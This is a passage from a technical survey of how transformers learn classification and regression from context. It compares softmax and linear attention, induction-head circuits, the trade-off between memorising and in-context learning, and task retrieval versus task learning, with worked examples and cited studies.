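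A labelled Gaussian-mixture prompt is not one Gaussian, because its tokens form a cluster for each class. *Softmax Attention on Gaussian Mixtures* gives the corresponding limit. For clusters with centres $m_k$, shares $\pi_k$ and a common covariance $\Gamma$, a head with value matrix $V$ and merged key-query matrix $U$ turns a query token $z$ into

$$V\Gamma U z + V\sum_k \alpha_k(z)\, m_k, \qquad \alpha_k(z) = \text{softmax}_k\big(\log\pi_k + m_k^\top U z\big).$$

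The first term is linear in the query. The second is a gate, which gives more weight to the centres that match the query.

The gate can correct one failure of the linear layer. Suppose that the head uses the labels as values and compares inputs through a matrix $W$. The formula then reduces to

$$\hat y = \tanh\!\Big(\tfrac12\Big[\log\frac{p_1}{p_0} + (\mu_1-\mu_0)^\top W x\Big]\Big).$$

With $W = \Lambda^{-1}$ and means of equal length, the expression in square brackets is the true log-odds. The head therefore includes the shift for unequal class frequencies, which the linear layer lacks. In the one-dimensional task with 80% positive labels, this shift moves the boundary from 0 to the best position, $-0.69$, and the same weights work for other class frequencies.

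High dimensions make this limit unreachable in practice. The weights $e^{x_i^\top\Lambda^{-1}x}$ vary so much that the weighted average within a class is about as noisy as a plain average over a fraction $e^{-v}$ of the examples, where $v = x^\top\Lambda^{-1}x$. With $\Lambda = I$, $d = 100$ and $R = 2$, $v$ is about 104, so no prompt is long enough. Making $W$ ten times smaller raises the fraction to about 35%. Most scores $t$ are then small enough that $e^t \approx 1 + t$, so the head behaves much like linear attention. But the term $\log(p_1/p_0)$ doesn't shrink with $W$, so the shift becomes ten times too large relative to the score.

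*Softmax Attention on Gaussian Mixtures* also proves results about training, but for one fixed classification task. In that setting, a single head can represent LDA exactly, including the shift for means of unequal length, because its weights can depend on the means. If the means are not exactly opposite, the loss has no suboptimal local minima, but the convergence proofs still require training to start near a suitable optimum. For balanced classes with opposite means, they instead allow a specially chosen starting point. These results don't show what a softmax layer learns from many tasks with different means.

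### When softmax attention selects examples

The gate is necessary for denoising, where the model has to recover a point's original position from a noisy copy. If the points come from two clusters, the best estimate moves the noisy point towards the centre of the cluster it probably belongs to, and the choice of centre depends nonlinearly on the point. With a fixed context, the output of stacked linear attention layers is linear in the query, so their error cannot get arbitrarily close to the optimum.

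Two softmax heads can exactly represent the best estimate when the two centres have equal length. With residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, one set of weights does this for every such pair of centres and any cluster proportions. The prompt supplies the centres, again in the limit of infinitely many noisy points.

Applying the same denoising step many times changes its effect. Suppose there are two equally common clusters, each consisting of a single point. If the points are more than two noise standard deviations apart, almost every input converges to one of two separate limits. Otherwise, all inputs converge to the midpoint.

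Classification also needs selection when the classes have irregular regions. Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax > Linear*, place five random prototypes on the unit sphere and give each input the class of its nearest prototype. The model sees 100 labelled points but not the prototypes. For unit-length inputs, a softmax layer can compute the class scores

$$c_\eta\sum_i y_i\,\frac{e^{x_i^\top x/\sigma^2}}{\sum_j e^{x_j^\top x/\sigma^2}},$$

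where $y_i$ is a vector with a one in the position of the example's class, $\sigma$ sets how near an example must be to count, and $c_\eta$ sets the confidence.

Softmax attention can be read as gradient descent in a kernel space. A kernel is a similarity function that equals an inner product after some fixed transformation of the inputs. For points on the unit sphere, the softmax numerator $e^{x_i^\top x/\sigma^2}$ is a constant multiple of the Gaussian kernel $e^{-\lVert x_i-x\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}$. If a linear classifier on the transformed inputs starts with zero weights and takes one gradient step on the classification loss, its score for each class is, up to a constant, the sum of the kernel values between the query and that class's examples. The softmax denominator acts as a learning rate that falls when many context examples are close to the query.

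In five dimensions, trained softmax layers made nearly the same predictions as this formula with its two constants fitted, and trained linear layers nearly matched one step of ordinary gradient descent. The softmax layers were clearly more accurate. In a two-dimensional example, the linear layer did badly on classes with small, dense regions because many nearby points from other classes outweighed those from the correct class.

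Most of the advantage came from learning $\sigma$. A softmax layer with $\sigma$ fixed at 1 gained little. Kernel gradient descent with a tuned $\sigma$ and a constant learning rate was about as accurate as the full softmax layer, but its loss was higher because it could not adjust its confidence to each prompt. Some training runs produced an opposite strategy, in which the layer attended to the most distant examples and ruled out their classes.

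A single gradient step from zero is also a vote weighted by similarity, because it doesn't use the classifier's errors. On Gaussian tasks with equal noise, concentrating attention on the most similar examples discards information from the others. With $d = 100$, $R = 2$ and 40 examples, copying the label of the example with the largest inner product with the query would be about 83% accurate, compared with 94% for plain averaging. A trained softmax layer should therefore keep its weights nearly even on those tasks.

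### Unlabelled context points help only deeper networks

A prompt can also contain inputs without labels. Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) study this case in *When and How Unlabeled Data Provably Improve In-Context Learning*, using the opposite-means recipe with equal noise in all directions and writing zero for each missing label. They prove that the best single layer of linear attention predicts the sign of $h^\top x$ and so ignores the unlabelled points. In one layer, those points could affect the prediction only through a term that doesn't depend on any label, and the label-flipping argument given earlier shows that such a term can't help.

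A second layer can again use $Sh$, and $S$ can be computed without labels. With unit noise and many points, $S$ approaches $I + \mu\mu^\top$. Multiplying $h$ by it stretches the part along $\mu$ by a factor of $1 + R^2$ and leaves the noise perpendicular to $\mu$ unchanged. For $d = 100$, $R = 2$ and ten labelled examples, one multiplication raises the accuracy from 85% to about 97%, given enough unlabelled points. Further multiplications bring it closer to the limit of 98%. The unlabelled points are enough to estimate the line on which the means lie, so labels are needed only to determine which end is positive.

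Here the network adds $Sh$ to $h$, because the data spread most widely along the direction between the classes. On the rotated tasks, the widest spread is mostly noise, so the network subtracts $Sh$ instead. The network therefore has to learn the sign during pretraining.

More layers produce higher powers. Li, Chang and colleagues show that a network of $L$ layers can compute directions of the form

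$$a_0 h + a_1 S h + a_2 S^2 h + \dots$$

with powers up to order $3^L$. The power grows so quickly because layers can transform the inputs as well as the labels. This may also explain why two layers nearly sufficed in Kumano's simulation with $r = 10$.

Each multiplication resembles a round of expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard method for incomplete data. A round uses the current direction to assign every point a provisional label, then uses those labels to compute a new direction. In experiments with about ten labelled examples, adding up to roughly 10,000 unlabelled points did not help a network with one linear layer but clearly helped networks with two or five. The paper also applies the idea to pretrained models for tabular data. Feeding their predictions back as provisional labels improved accuracy on real datasets.

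Liu and Yang (2026), in *Unlabeled Data Can Provably Enhance In-Context Learning of Transformers*, prove a result for several classes and a network with softmax attention. Their four-layer transformer runs repeatedly and writes its current estimates of the class means into the prompt after each round. The fourth layer computes the starting estimate from the labelled examples. The first layer uses softmax to estimate how likely each unlabelled point is to belong to each class, and the second and third update the means.

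With $n$ labelled and $u$ unlabelled points, the squared error of the estimated means is at most of order $1/(n + u^{1/4})$. Up to constants, 10,000 unlabelled points therefore lower this bound as much as ten labelled ones, although they may help more in practice. The proof also needs enough labelled examples to give a good initial estimate.

The training result is narrower, because Liu and Yang train only the first layer and fix the last three by hand. The training targets are the intermediate estimates of a reference EM algorithm. The first layer's comparison matrix converges to the inverse noise covariance. The single linear layer also approaches this matrix, up to a constant factor, as its training prompts get longer. In a small experiment with three classes, three dimensions and five labelled examples, adding up to 20 unlabelled points made the network more accurate than the best classifier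 that uses only the labelled ones.

### Three softmax layers compared with one linear layer

Shen and colleagues also trained a three-layer softmax transformer. Its errors fell as training and test prompts grew longer and rose with the number of classes, as they did for the single linear layer. The one-layer theory therefore predicts at least the direction of these effects in the deeper softmax model.

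The deeper transformer was more robust to training tasks that broke the theory's assumptions. In one experiment, each class mean came from a Gaussian centred at $(k, \dots, k)$, with $k$ drawn at random from 0 to 9. In the other, the training tasks used a mix of four diagonal covariance matrices, with most variances between 2 and 4.

All test tasks in these two experiments shared one covariance and had means of equal length. The results therefore show how well each model performs after training on unsuitable tasks, but not whether three softmax layers can classify tasks with means of unequal length or infer a new covariance from the prompt. The three-layer model also differs from the linear layer in both depth and type of attention, so the comparison doesn't show which of them helps.

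The deeper transformer also beat LDA and softmax regression fitted to the context, but so did the single linear layer. This advantage comes largely from the covariance both models learned in pretraining, so it does not necessarily mean that they learn better from the prompt.

### A recursion read from trained weights

Lutz and colleagues tried to work out which algorithm trained softmax transformers had learned by examining their weights. In their main task, all inputs come from a single standard Gaussian in seven dimensions, rather than from a separate Gaussian cluster for each class. An input's class depends on which of three random directions it aligns with best, and many points lie close to a class boundary. Networks with one, two and five layers were about as accurate as logistic regression and a linear support vector machine, and accuracy improved with depth.

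The weights of such a network are hard to interpret because each layer can store its results in an arbitrary coordinate system. But the task is symmetric, in that reordering the input coordinates doesn't change the answer and renaming the classes changes only the answer's name. Lutz and colleagues therefore randomly reorder the input coordinates and the class coordinates before every attention layer and undo the reordering afterwards. A network trained this way can't rely on particular coordinates.

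After averaging over five training runs, its probabilities for the correct class on 10,000 tasks nearly matched those of an ordinary network, with $R^2$ above 0.98. The two networks also responded similarly to small changes in the query, and somewhat less similarly to changes in the context examples.

The weights of the symmetric network were close to a simple pattern with four numbers per layer, $\alpha$, $\gamma$, $\alpha'$ and $\gamma'$. Let $X_\ell$ and $Y_\ell$ hold the inputs and labels of the context examples at layer $\ell$, one example per row, and let a tilde mean that the query is included as well. After subtracting each label vector's average over the classes, the layer computes

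$$A_\ell = \text{softmax}\big(\alpha_\ell \tilde X_\ell X_\ell^\top + \gamma_\ell \tilde Y_\ell Y_\ell^\top\big),$$

$$\tilde X_{\ell+1} = \tilde X_\ell + \alpha'_\ell A_\ell X_\ell, \qquad \tilde Y_{\ell+1} = \tilde Y_\ell + \gamma'_\ell A_\ell Y_\ell .$$

Examples count as similar if they have similar inputs or similar labels. Each token then adds to its input a weighted average of the context inputs, and to its label the same weighted average of the context labels. The three film reviews from the first attention example illustrate one layer, with labels written as $\pm1$ and the parameters $(1, 5, 0.08, 0.1)$ from one of the paper's simulations:

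| Token | Input before | Input after | Label before | Label after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review 1 | (2, 0) | (2.15, 0.01) | +1 | +1.10 |
| Review 2 | (1, 1) | (1.12, 1.04) | +1 | +1.10 |
| Review 3 | (−2, 1) | (−2.16, 1.08) | −1 | −1.10 |
| Query | (1, 0) | (1.13, 0.02) | 0 | +0.10 |

The classes move apart, and the query moves with the positive reviews. Its label is now slightly positive, so it attends to them even more in the next layer. Lutz and colleagues prove that this feedback favors the correct class by a growing margin if the classes start well separated and the query starts closer to the correct one. Their main task doesn't generally meet these conditions because many of its points lie near the class boundaries.

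The recursion's outputs agree less closely with the ordinary network's, with $R^2$ about 0.9. The $R^2$ of 0.98 comes from comparing two trained networks, so it is only weak evidence of how accurate the equations are.

Lutz and colleagues found the same weight pattern after retraining on other tasks. In one, each input belongs to the nearest of several random centres. In another, they moved the inputs slightly towards their class directions and kept only eight labels. The model's accuracy on this task rose from about 75% to over 80% when they included up to 120 unlabelled points. Logistic regression and the support vector machine did not improve because they can't use unlabelled points.

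### Which algorithm do small transformers learn?

Lutz and colleagues call gradient descent a misleading description of in-context classification. Gradient descent keeps the data fixed and improves a classifier step by step. Their recursion has no separate classifier and instead changes the inputs and labels. They add that earlier work found that the apparent match between in-context learning and gradient descent depends on how similarity is measured.

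Zhang and Cao (2026), in *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*, prove the most direct theorem supporting the opposing account for softmax networks. They show that $L$ softmax layers can carry out exactly $L$ steps of gradient descent on the logistic loss of the context examples, with each step rescaled by a factor. The theorem holds for any context examples, but it shows only that suitable weights exist.

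| Account | What the layers compute | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate LDA (Shen and colleagues) | signed average, rescaled by a stored inverse covariance | proof that training one linear layer leads there |
| Powers of $S$ (Kumano; Li, Chang and colleagues) | combinations of $h$, $Sh$, $S^2h$ and so on | proofs for linear attention; simulations |
| Kernel gradient step (Dragutinović and colleagues) | vote weighted by similarity to the query | close match with trained one-layer softmax networks |
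| Normalised gradient descent (Zhang and Cao) | one step on the logistic loss per layer | proof that suitable weights exist |
| EM (Liu and Yang) | provisional labels, then new class means | hand-built network with a trained first layer |
| Joint update of inputs and labels (Lutz and colleagues) | averages over similar examples | equations read from trained softmax networks |

Several of these accounts agree for one layer but differ from the second layer onwards. With linear attention, the signed average is a gradient step from zero, and it is also LDA when the noise is equal in all directions. With softmax attention, the query's first label update in Lutz and colleagues' recursion has the same form as the kernel gradient step, because the query has no label yet.

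Different descriptions can still lead to the same rule. On a balanced context with opposite means, least-squares regression on the labels converges to the direction $(\Sigma + \mu\mu^\top)^{-1}\mu$, which is a positive multiple of $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. Gradient descent on the squared error therefore ends at the LDA direction, and its intermediate steps are combinations of $h$, $Sh$ and higher powers of $S$ applied to $h$.

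Gradient descent and the recursion are easier to tell apart by their internal steps than by their final answers. A network that performs gradient descent by changing label entries stores the remaining errors in those entries, and the errors shrink as the fit improves. In the recursion with positive parameters, the stored labels grow, as in the table of film reviews. Lutz and colleagues have the most direct evidence for deep softmax networks, because they start from trained weights. Their evidence covers only networks with one attention head per layer and no fully connected layers, and an $R^2$ of 0.9 leaves some of the behaviour unexplained.

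Predictions on Gaussian tasks with equal noise can't show which procedure a network uses, because plain averaging is optimal and most of these procedures can imitate it. Kumano's rotated tasks would be a sharper test, because the best rule there must reduce the influence of noisy directions. The recursion with positive parameters increases that influence when its softmax weights are nearly even, since it stretches the inputs most in the directions where they already spread most. A softmax network that solved those tasks well would need parameters with other signs, or a different algorithm.

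## Which training data produce learning from context

Every sequence in the Gaussian recipe has a new $\mu$, so memorising which inputs are positive doesn't help. In text, however, "Positive" means much the same in millions of documents, so a language model can store such associations in its weights. It also sees many passages in which earlier lines help to predict later ones. If in-weights learning and in-context learning would both lower the training loss, either could emerge. Flipping the context labels always flips the answer of a single linear layer, so such a layer can't store labels and can't be used to test which kind of learning emerges. Researchers have therefore studied the question in softmax transformers, mostly on tasks whose labels stay fixed throughout training.

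### Handwritten characters with fixed labels

Chan, Santoro and colleagues ran the basic experiment in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022). They used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters with 20 drawings of each, and gave every character a fixed label. A 12-layer transformer was given eight labelled drawings and had to predict the label of a ninth. In "bursty" sequences, three of the eight drawings showed the same character as the ninth, and three showed one other character. The network could solve these either by having learned the character's label in training or by copying the label of a similar drawing in the sequence. The remaining sequences contained random characters, so usually only labels learned in training helped.

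Two tests distinguish the strategies. The test for in-context learning uses characters that were absent from training and assigns them the labels 0 and 1 at random, so guessing is right half the time. The test for in-weights learning uses characters from training with their usual labels, but the query's character doesn't appear in the context. Guessing is right about once in 1,600 times on this test.

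Chan and colleagues found that in-context learning improved with the share of bursty sequences and with the number of characters. They raised the number of characters from 100 to 1,600, and then to 12,800 by rotating and mirroring the drawings. In-context learning also improved when drawings of the same character varied more. This variation makes the drawings harder to match, but it hindered memorising even more. All three changes weakened in-weights learning.

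When all characters were equally common, no network kept both abilities. Both remained when the frequency of the $k$-th most common character was proportional to $k^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha = 1$, which is roughly how word frequencies are distributed in many languages. Recurrent networks of the same size didn't learn from context when trained on the same data, so the architecture matters too.

### The same choice with Gaussian clusters

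Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, replaced the drawings with points from $K$ Gaussian clusters. An item from cluster $k$ is

$$x = \frac{\mu_k + \varepsilon\,\eta}{\sqrt{1+\varepsilon^2}},$$

where the coordinates of $\mu_k$ and of the noise $\eta$ are independent Gaussians with variance $1/d$. The number $\varepsilon$ sets the spread within a cluster, and the cluster frequencies again follow $k^{-\alpha}$. Each cluster keeps one of $L = 32$ labels throughout training. Because $K$ is much larger than $L$, many unrelated clusters share a label. The standard settings are $d = 63$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $\alpha = 0$ and eight context examples, at least one of them from the query's cluster.

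To test in-context learning, Reddy drew new clusters and gave them existing labels at random, or swapped the labels of familiar clusters. To test in-weights learning, Reddy drew the query and the context independently, so that the query's cluster was unlikely to appear among the examples. A network with two attention layers and a small classifier reproduced Chan and colleagues' main results:

| Change in the training data | In-context learning | In-weights learning |
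|---|---|---|
| More clusters | stronger | weaker |
| More context examples from the query's cluster | stronger | weaker |
| Larger spread $\varepsilon$ | stronger | weaker |
| Frequencies with $\alpha = 1$ | present | present for common clusters |
| Some sequences with randomly drawn clusters | absent at the end of training | present |

Reddy suggests that the network learns the two strategies independently, at different speeds, until almost no loss remains. More clusters or a larger spread slow down memorising, and more examples from the query's cluster speed up in-context learning. With $\alpha = 1$, the network quickly memorises the common clusters, but the many rare ones still cause errors until it learns to use the context. Memorising then stops because hardly any loss remains. With $\alpha$ above 1, the rare clusters contribute too little loss to make the network learn to use the context.

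This task is much easier to solve from context than the earlier Gaussian tasks. Two items from the same cluster have an inner product of about 0.99, and items from different clusters have one of about $0 \pm 0.13$. With the noise rescaled to unit variance, the cluster means have length $\sqrt{63}/0.1 \approx 79$, compared with $R = 2$ in the earlier worked examples. One matching example is enough, so Reddy's results concern whether a network learns to use its context at all, rather than how well it combines many weak examples.

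### The induction-head circuit

The networks in the earlier proofs received each context example as a single token containing both $x_i$ and $y_i$. Reddy's network receives items and labels as separate tokens, as in text, so it first has to connect them. It does this with an induction head, a circuit that spans two layers:

1. In the first layer, each label token attends to the token just before it, which is its item.
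2. The layer copies the item's content into an unused part of the label token's vector.
3. In the second layer, the query attends to the label token whose copied item resembles the query.
4. The layer copies that label to the query's position, where the classifier reads it.

In the film-review prompt, each "Positive" or "Negative" would then contain a copy of the review before it, and the new review would receive the label whose copy is most similar to it. The Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of articles on how transformers work internally, had already linked such heads to in-context learning in language models.

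Reddy has good evidence that the circuit causes the ability. In all six training runs, the attention patterns of steps 1 and 3 appeared exactly when accuracy jumped. A simplified model, with one adjustable number for step 1, one for step 3 and a classifier, also reproduced the effects of all the data properties.

### Why the ability appears suddenly

Before the jump, accuracy on new clusters rises slowly from 1/32 towards 1/8, because the network learns to guess one of the eight labels in the context. A simplified loss function shows how this prepares the jump:

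$$\log\!\big(1 + (N-1)e^{-z} + (L-N)e^{-z'}\big),$$

$$z = c\,\frac{e^y-1}{e^y+2N}, \qquad z' = c\,\frac{e^y}{e^y+2N}, \qquad y = b\,\frac{e^a}{e^a+N}.$$

Here $a$ is the strength of step 1, $b$ is the strength of step 3, and $c$ measures how well the classifier reads the labels it receives. All three start at zero, where the loss is flat in $a$ and $b$ but has slope $-(L-N)/(L(2N+1))$ in $c$, or about $-0.04$ for $L = 32$ and $N = 8$. Gradient descent therefore begins by increasing $c$, which corresponds to guessing among the labels in the context. Once $c$ is positive, increasing $b$ also lowers the loss, and once $b$ is positive, so does increasing $a$. As each number grows, the loss becomes steeper in the others, so it falls slowly for a long time and then drops suddenly.

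If the context always contains every label once, then $L = N$ and the initial slope in $c$ vanishes too. Guessing among the labels in the context is no better than guessing among all labels, so the network has no easy way to start reducing its loss. The network learned the in-context solution in only two of Reddy's six runs under this condition.

On other tasks, accuracy can jump several times during training. In *Beyond Induction Heads* (2025), the network has to infer which of $T$ tasks the examples come from, so copying a label is not enough. Its accuracy was about $1/T$ while it ignored the context, about 75% once it attended to the context labels, and 100% after it learned to use the complete examples.

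### A race between memorising and generalising

Chan and colleagues found that more classes favour in-context learning. This may be because the network's memory fills up. Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, argue instead that memorising takes longer when there is more to memorise.

The training data used $K$ random points in 63 dimensions, each with a permanent random label of $+1$ or $-1$. Each sequence had 100 labelled points, and the query was an exact copy of one of them. Because each token contained both a point and its label, one attention layer followed by a small fully connected network was enough for the task. When $K$ was well below $10^4$, the trained network had memorised the labels and couldn't label new points correctly. When $K$ was well above $10^4$, it used the context instead of memorising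 the labels.

To explain the threshold, Nguyen and Reddy treat the network as two independent parts whose scores add up. The fully connected part memorises. The attention part computes $w$ times a softmax-weighted average of the context labels, where a number $\beta$ sets how strongly the weights favour points similar to the query. Early in training,

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \frac{c_1}{N}\big(e^\beta - c_2 w\big), \qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt} = \frac{c_1}{N}\,w\,e^\beta .$$

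The factor $c_2$ lies between 0 and 1, and $c_1$ is the average probability that the memorising part still assigns to the wrong label. $c_1$ starts at about one half and falls as memorising succeeds, which slows learning in the attention part. If the network memorises everything first, $c_1$ reaches zero and in-context learning never develops.

When the network does not memorise, in-context learning takes a time proportional to $Ne^{-\beta_0}$, where $\beta_0$ is the random starting value of $\beta$. In separate measurements, the time needed to memorise $K$ labels grew as $K^{0.7}$. The two times are equal when $K$ is proportional to $N^{1/0.7} = N^{1.43}$. The measured exponent for the full network's threshold was 1.41, so doubling the context length requires about 2.7 times as many distinct points.

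This close agreement is strong evidence for the race. Capacity can't explain the threshold in this network, because its memorising part could learn sets of up to 50,000 points, five times the threshold. Nguyen and Reddy also trained about 250 networks near the threshold, differing only in their random seeds. Most learned from context either early or not at all, as expected if small differences in $\beta_0$ decide the race.

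The linear dependence on $N$ also held for a two-layer transformer. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) likewise finds that induction heads form later when contexts are longer. It suggests that burstiness may help by bringing items of the same class closer together, which shortens the effective context.

### In-context learning can fade

In-context learning can emerge and then fade as training continues. Chan and colleagues had stopped training after 500,000 steps. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained for up to 50 million steps on the same kind of task, with 1,600 characters and only bursty sequences. In-context accuracy rose and then declined while the training loss kept falling. The context was always sufficient to solve the training task, so the task did not obviously require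 a change in the network's strategy.

Making the network deeper had no consistent effect on the decline of in-context learning. More characters slowed the decline, and so did frequencies with $\alpha = 1$, but with $\alpha = 2$ in-context learning never appeared. More drawings per character raised the peak but sped up the decline. Singh and colleagues also built classes from the token vectors of LLaMA, a family of language models, and in-context learning faded on those too. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024) used 20 common characters and 1,603 rare ones. In-context learning appeared first on the rare characters and faded as the training data grew.

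Nguyen and Reddy's model can explain the fading if training penalises large values of $w$. Once the attention part works, the loss is approximately

$$A\,e^{-w} + \tfrac12\lambda w^2,$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty and $A$ falls as memorising progresses. Memorising is now very slow, because little loss remains, but it continues. As $A$ shrinks, a large $w$ saves less and less loss while the penalty stays the same, so $w$ declines to zero. Without the penalty, $w$ keeps growing and the ability lasts.

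This seems to conflict with Singh and colleagues' finding that stronger regularisation, a penalty on large weights, reduces fading. The results probably differ because Nguyen and Reddy penalised the attention head more heavily than the memorising part, whereas a penalty on the whole network also discourages memorising. They note that such effects are hard to separate in larger networks.

In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) studied what replaces in-context learning in a smaller network. They trained two attention layers on 12,800 characters, with two labelled drawings before each query. The network ended up memorising which label belongs to which character, but could use this knowledge only to choose among labels in the prompt. Its accuracy was 98.7% when the correct label was present, even next to the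 wrong drawing, but barely better than chance when that label was missing. The researchers had expected pure in-weights learning, which would not need the label in the prompt. A film-review classifier of this kind would need to see the word "Positive" in the prompt, but the word could follow any of the reviews.

The hybrid strategy and in-context learning use nearly the same second layer, which finds a label and copies it. As the network moves from in-context learning to the hybrid strategy, label tokens in the first layer stop attending to the preceding item and attend to themselves. The shared second layer helps in-context learning to start. When the labels changed in every sequence, so that only in-context learning could work, the network had difficulty learning the task from scratch. It learned quickly when the researchers gave it the second layer of a network that had ended with the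 hybrid strategy. In this case, in-context learning developed faster with data that allowed memorising than with data that ruled it out.

In-context learning lasted when the matching context example was an exact copy of the query. It also lasted in a 12-layer transformer trained this way, with no sign of decline during the experiment. Variation within a class therefore seems to help in-context learning emerge, by making memorising harder, but to put it at a disadvantage later, because the network has to match the query to a different drawing each time, while the stored label never changes.

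### How many regression tasks are enough

In the regression experiments of Garg and colleagues, every prompt normally had a new weight vector. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) instead drew a fixed set of weight vectors and reused them throughout training. They used eight-dimensional inputs, up to 16 context examples and label noise with a variance of 0.25.

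Two rules serve as standards of comparison. The best rule for the training tasks averages the stored weight vectors $w_i$, each weighted in proportion to

$$\exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j - w_i^\top x_j)^2\Big),$$

so vectors that fit the context well count most. For new tasks, ridge regression is best.

With up to about 64 tasks, an eight-layer transformer behaved like the stored-vector rule and did poorly on new tasks. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression. Additional training brought the network closer to the stored-vector rule until the number of tasks passed a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768. Above that threshold, it brought the network closer to ridge regression, even though the stored-vector rule would have given a lower training loss. For a four-layer network, the threshold was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks.

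The threshold roughly doubled each time the dimension doubled, from about $2^{14}$ tasks in eight dimensions to $2^{16}$ in 32. This is much slower than the growth in the number of tasks needed to cover all directions, which is exponential in the dimension. Stronger weight decay lowered the threshold but made predictions worse.

Below the threshold, the four-layer network first approached ridge regression and then moved away from it. Good performance on new tasks at one point in training therefore doesn't guarantee good performance later, and Garg and colleagues' success with 10,000 stored vectors might not have lasted with more training.

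### How much data each strategy needs

*In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (Cagnetta and Christensen, 2026) derives how much data each strategy needs in a simple model of text. The model has $B$ topics, each a random probability distribution over a vocabulary of $V$ words. Each document consists of $T$ words drawn independently from one randomly chosen topic. The network is trained on $n$ documents to predict the next word.

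The in-context solution counts words. If the word $a$ appears $C_a$ times in the first $t$ words, the best prediction for a new topic gives $a$ probability $(C_a+1)/(t+V)$ of coming next. The specialised solution stores all $B$ topics, works out which one the document comes from and uses it to predict the next word. It does better on the training topics because identifying one of $B$ known topics takes only about $\log B$ words, whereas estimating a new topic takes at least about $V$ words.

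The specialised solution requires learning about $BV$ numbers. Even for a learner that makes the best possible use of the data, the average excess loss is about

$$\frac{B(V-1)}{2nT},$$

so specialisation needs the $nT$ training words to outnumber $BV$. The counting rule belongs to a family of linear maps with only $V^2$ numbers. It becomes worth learning at about $V^2/(2TG)$ documents, where $G$ is the average reduction in loss compared with giving every word the same probability. This amount doesn't depend on the number of topics.

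One of the paper's examples has 512 topics, 32 words and documents of length 128. The calculated value of $G$ is about 0.23, so the counting rule should appear at around 17 documents and specialisation at around 128. Between those points, the network treats new and familiar topics alike. With far fewer than about 70 topics, specialisation would come first and there would be no such interval.

One-layer transformers followed both scales without any fitted constants. As the training set grew, their loss on new topics fell, then rose once the number of training words reached about $BV$. Cagnetta and Christensen conclude that fading is inevitable with enough data, unless a limit on the network or its training prevents specialisation.

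That exception matters for Raventós and colleagues' experiments. Storing 4,096 tasks in eight dimensions takes about 33,000 numbers. In its longest training runs, the four-layer network saw about a billion sequences, far more than this kind of count would require, and the threshold still didn't move. A lack of data therefore can't explain why the network failed to specialise. The cause must be the network itself or how gradient descent trains it.

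### Retrieving a task and learning a task

A model can also combine stored tasks with new information from the prompt. *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (Lin and Lee, 2024) describes this with a Gaussian mixture, but the mixture is a prior over regression tasks, as in Panwar and colleagues' work. Each component is a group of similar tasks with its own typical weight vector and inputs. Lin and Lee assume a model that makes the best possible predictions under this prior.

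The context examples then change the probability of each group (re-weighting) and move each group's centre towards the task in the prompt (shifting). In task retrieval, re-weighting dominates and the model mainly picks out a familiar task. In task learning, shifting dominates, so the examples determine the prediction and the prior hardly matters.

Suppose that a task is a single number $w$ and every input is 1, so that $w$ is also the correct answer. Two equally common groups are centred at $+1$ and $-1$. Tasks within a group have a variance of 0.01, and the model expects label noise with variance 1. If the prompt's task is $w = 0.5$ and its $M$ labels are all exactly 0.5, the centre of the first group moves to $(1 + 0.01M \cdot 0.5)/(1 + 0.01M)$:

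| Context examples $M$ | Probability of the first group | Its centre | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Ten examples are enough for the model to retrieve the nearest familiar task, but it needs hundreds to learn the actual one. (The prediction after one example is good only by accident, because it averages two wrong answers.) Additional examples can therefore make predictions worse before they make them better. Lin and Lee offer this as an explanation for GPT-3's results on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Its accuracy was 76.2% with no examples, 72.5% with one and 86.4% with several.

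They also gave GPT-4 examples of an altered form of addition. The table shows its error rates when the correct answer is the ordinary sum and when it is the altered one:

| Context examples | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error on ordinary addition | 75.0% | 36.2% | 33.9% | 49.3% | 79.3% | 85.1% |
| Error on altered addition | 100.0% | 98.3% | 95.9% | 60.5% | 24.4% | 16.8% |

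With one or two examples, GPT-4 mostly gave the ordinary sum, and with eight or more it mostly followed the altered rule. The theory predicts this order, but it concerns linear regression, and the experiment shows only GPT-4's answers, not how it reached them.

Raventós and colleagues' two standards are extreme cases of the same prior. If each group contains a single task, the group's centre can't shift, so only retrieval is possible. A single broad group gives ridge regression, which is pure learning. But once there were enough training tasks, their transformers departed from the best rule for those tasks, so a Bayesian account based on the training tasks alone can't predict when a trained network will learn a new task.

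### Evidence from language-model pretraining

*What Survives the Reset* (2026) tests the role of the induction circuit in language models that receive a preliminary round of training on natural-language text. After 10 million words of the main pretraining, their perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) was 45% lower than that of models starting from random weights, but after 300 million words it was only 1% lower.

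Most of the head start came from one circuit, made up of induction heads, the heads that attend to the previous token, and the first-layer components that feed both. Transplanting only this circuit into a randomly initialized model recovered about 80% of the head start at 30 million words. Removing the previous-token heads cut one induction head's score from 0.70 to 0.01, as expected if step 3 of Reddy's circuit depends on the first two steps.

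The shrinking advantage suggests that ordinary text soon leads a model to build the circuit anyway. It doesn't show whether in-context learning fades later, because perplexity doesn't separate that ability from stored knowledge. Singh and colleagues' LLaMA experiment doesn't show this either, since only the token vectors came from a language model and the sequences were artificial. In the small networks, rare classes slowed the fading and exact repetition stopped it. Text contains many rare names and phrases that recur word for word within a document, so in-context learning may be less likely to fade in language models than in networks trained on drawings.

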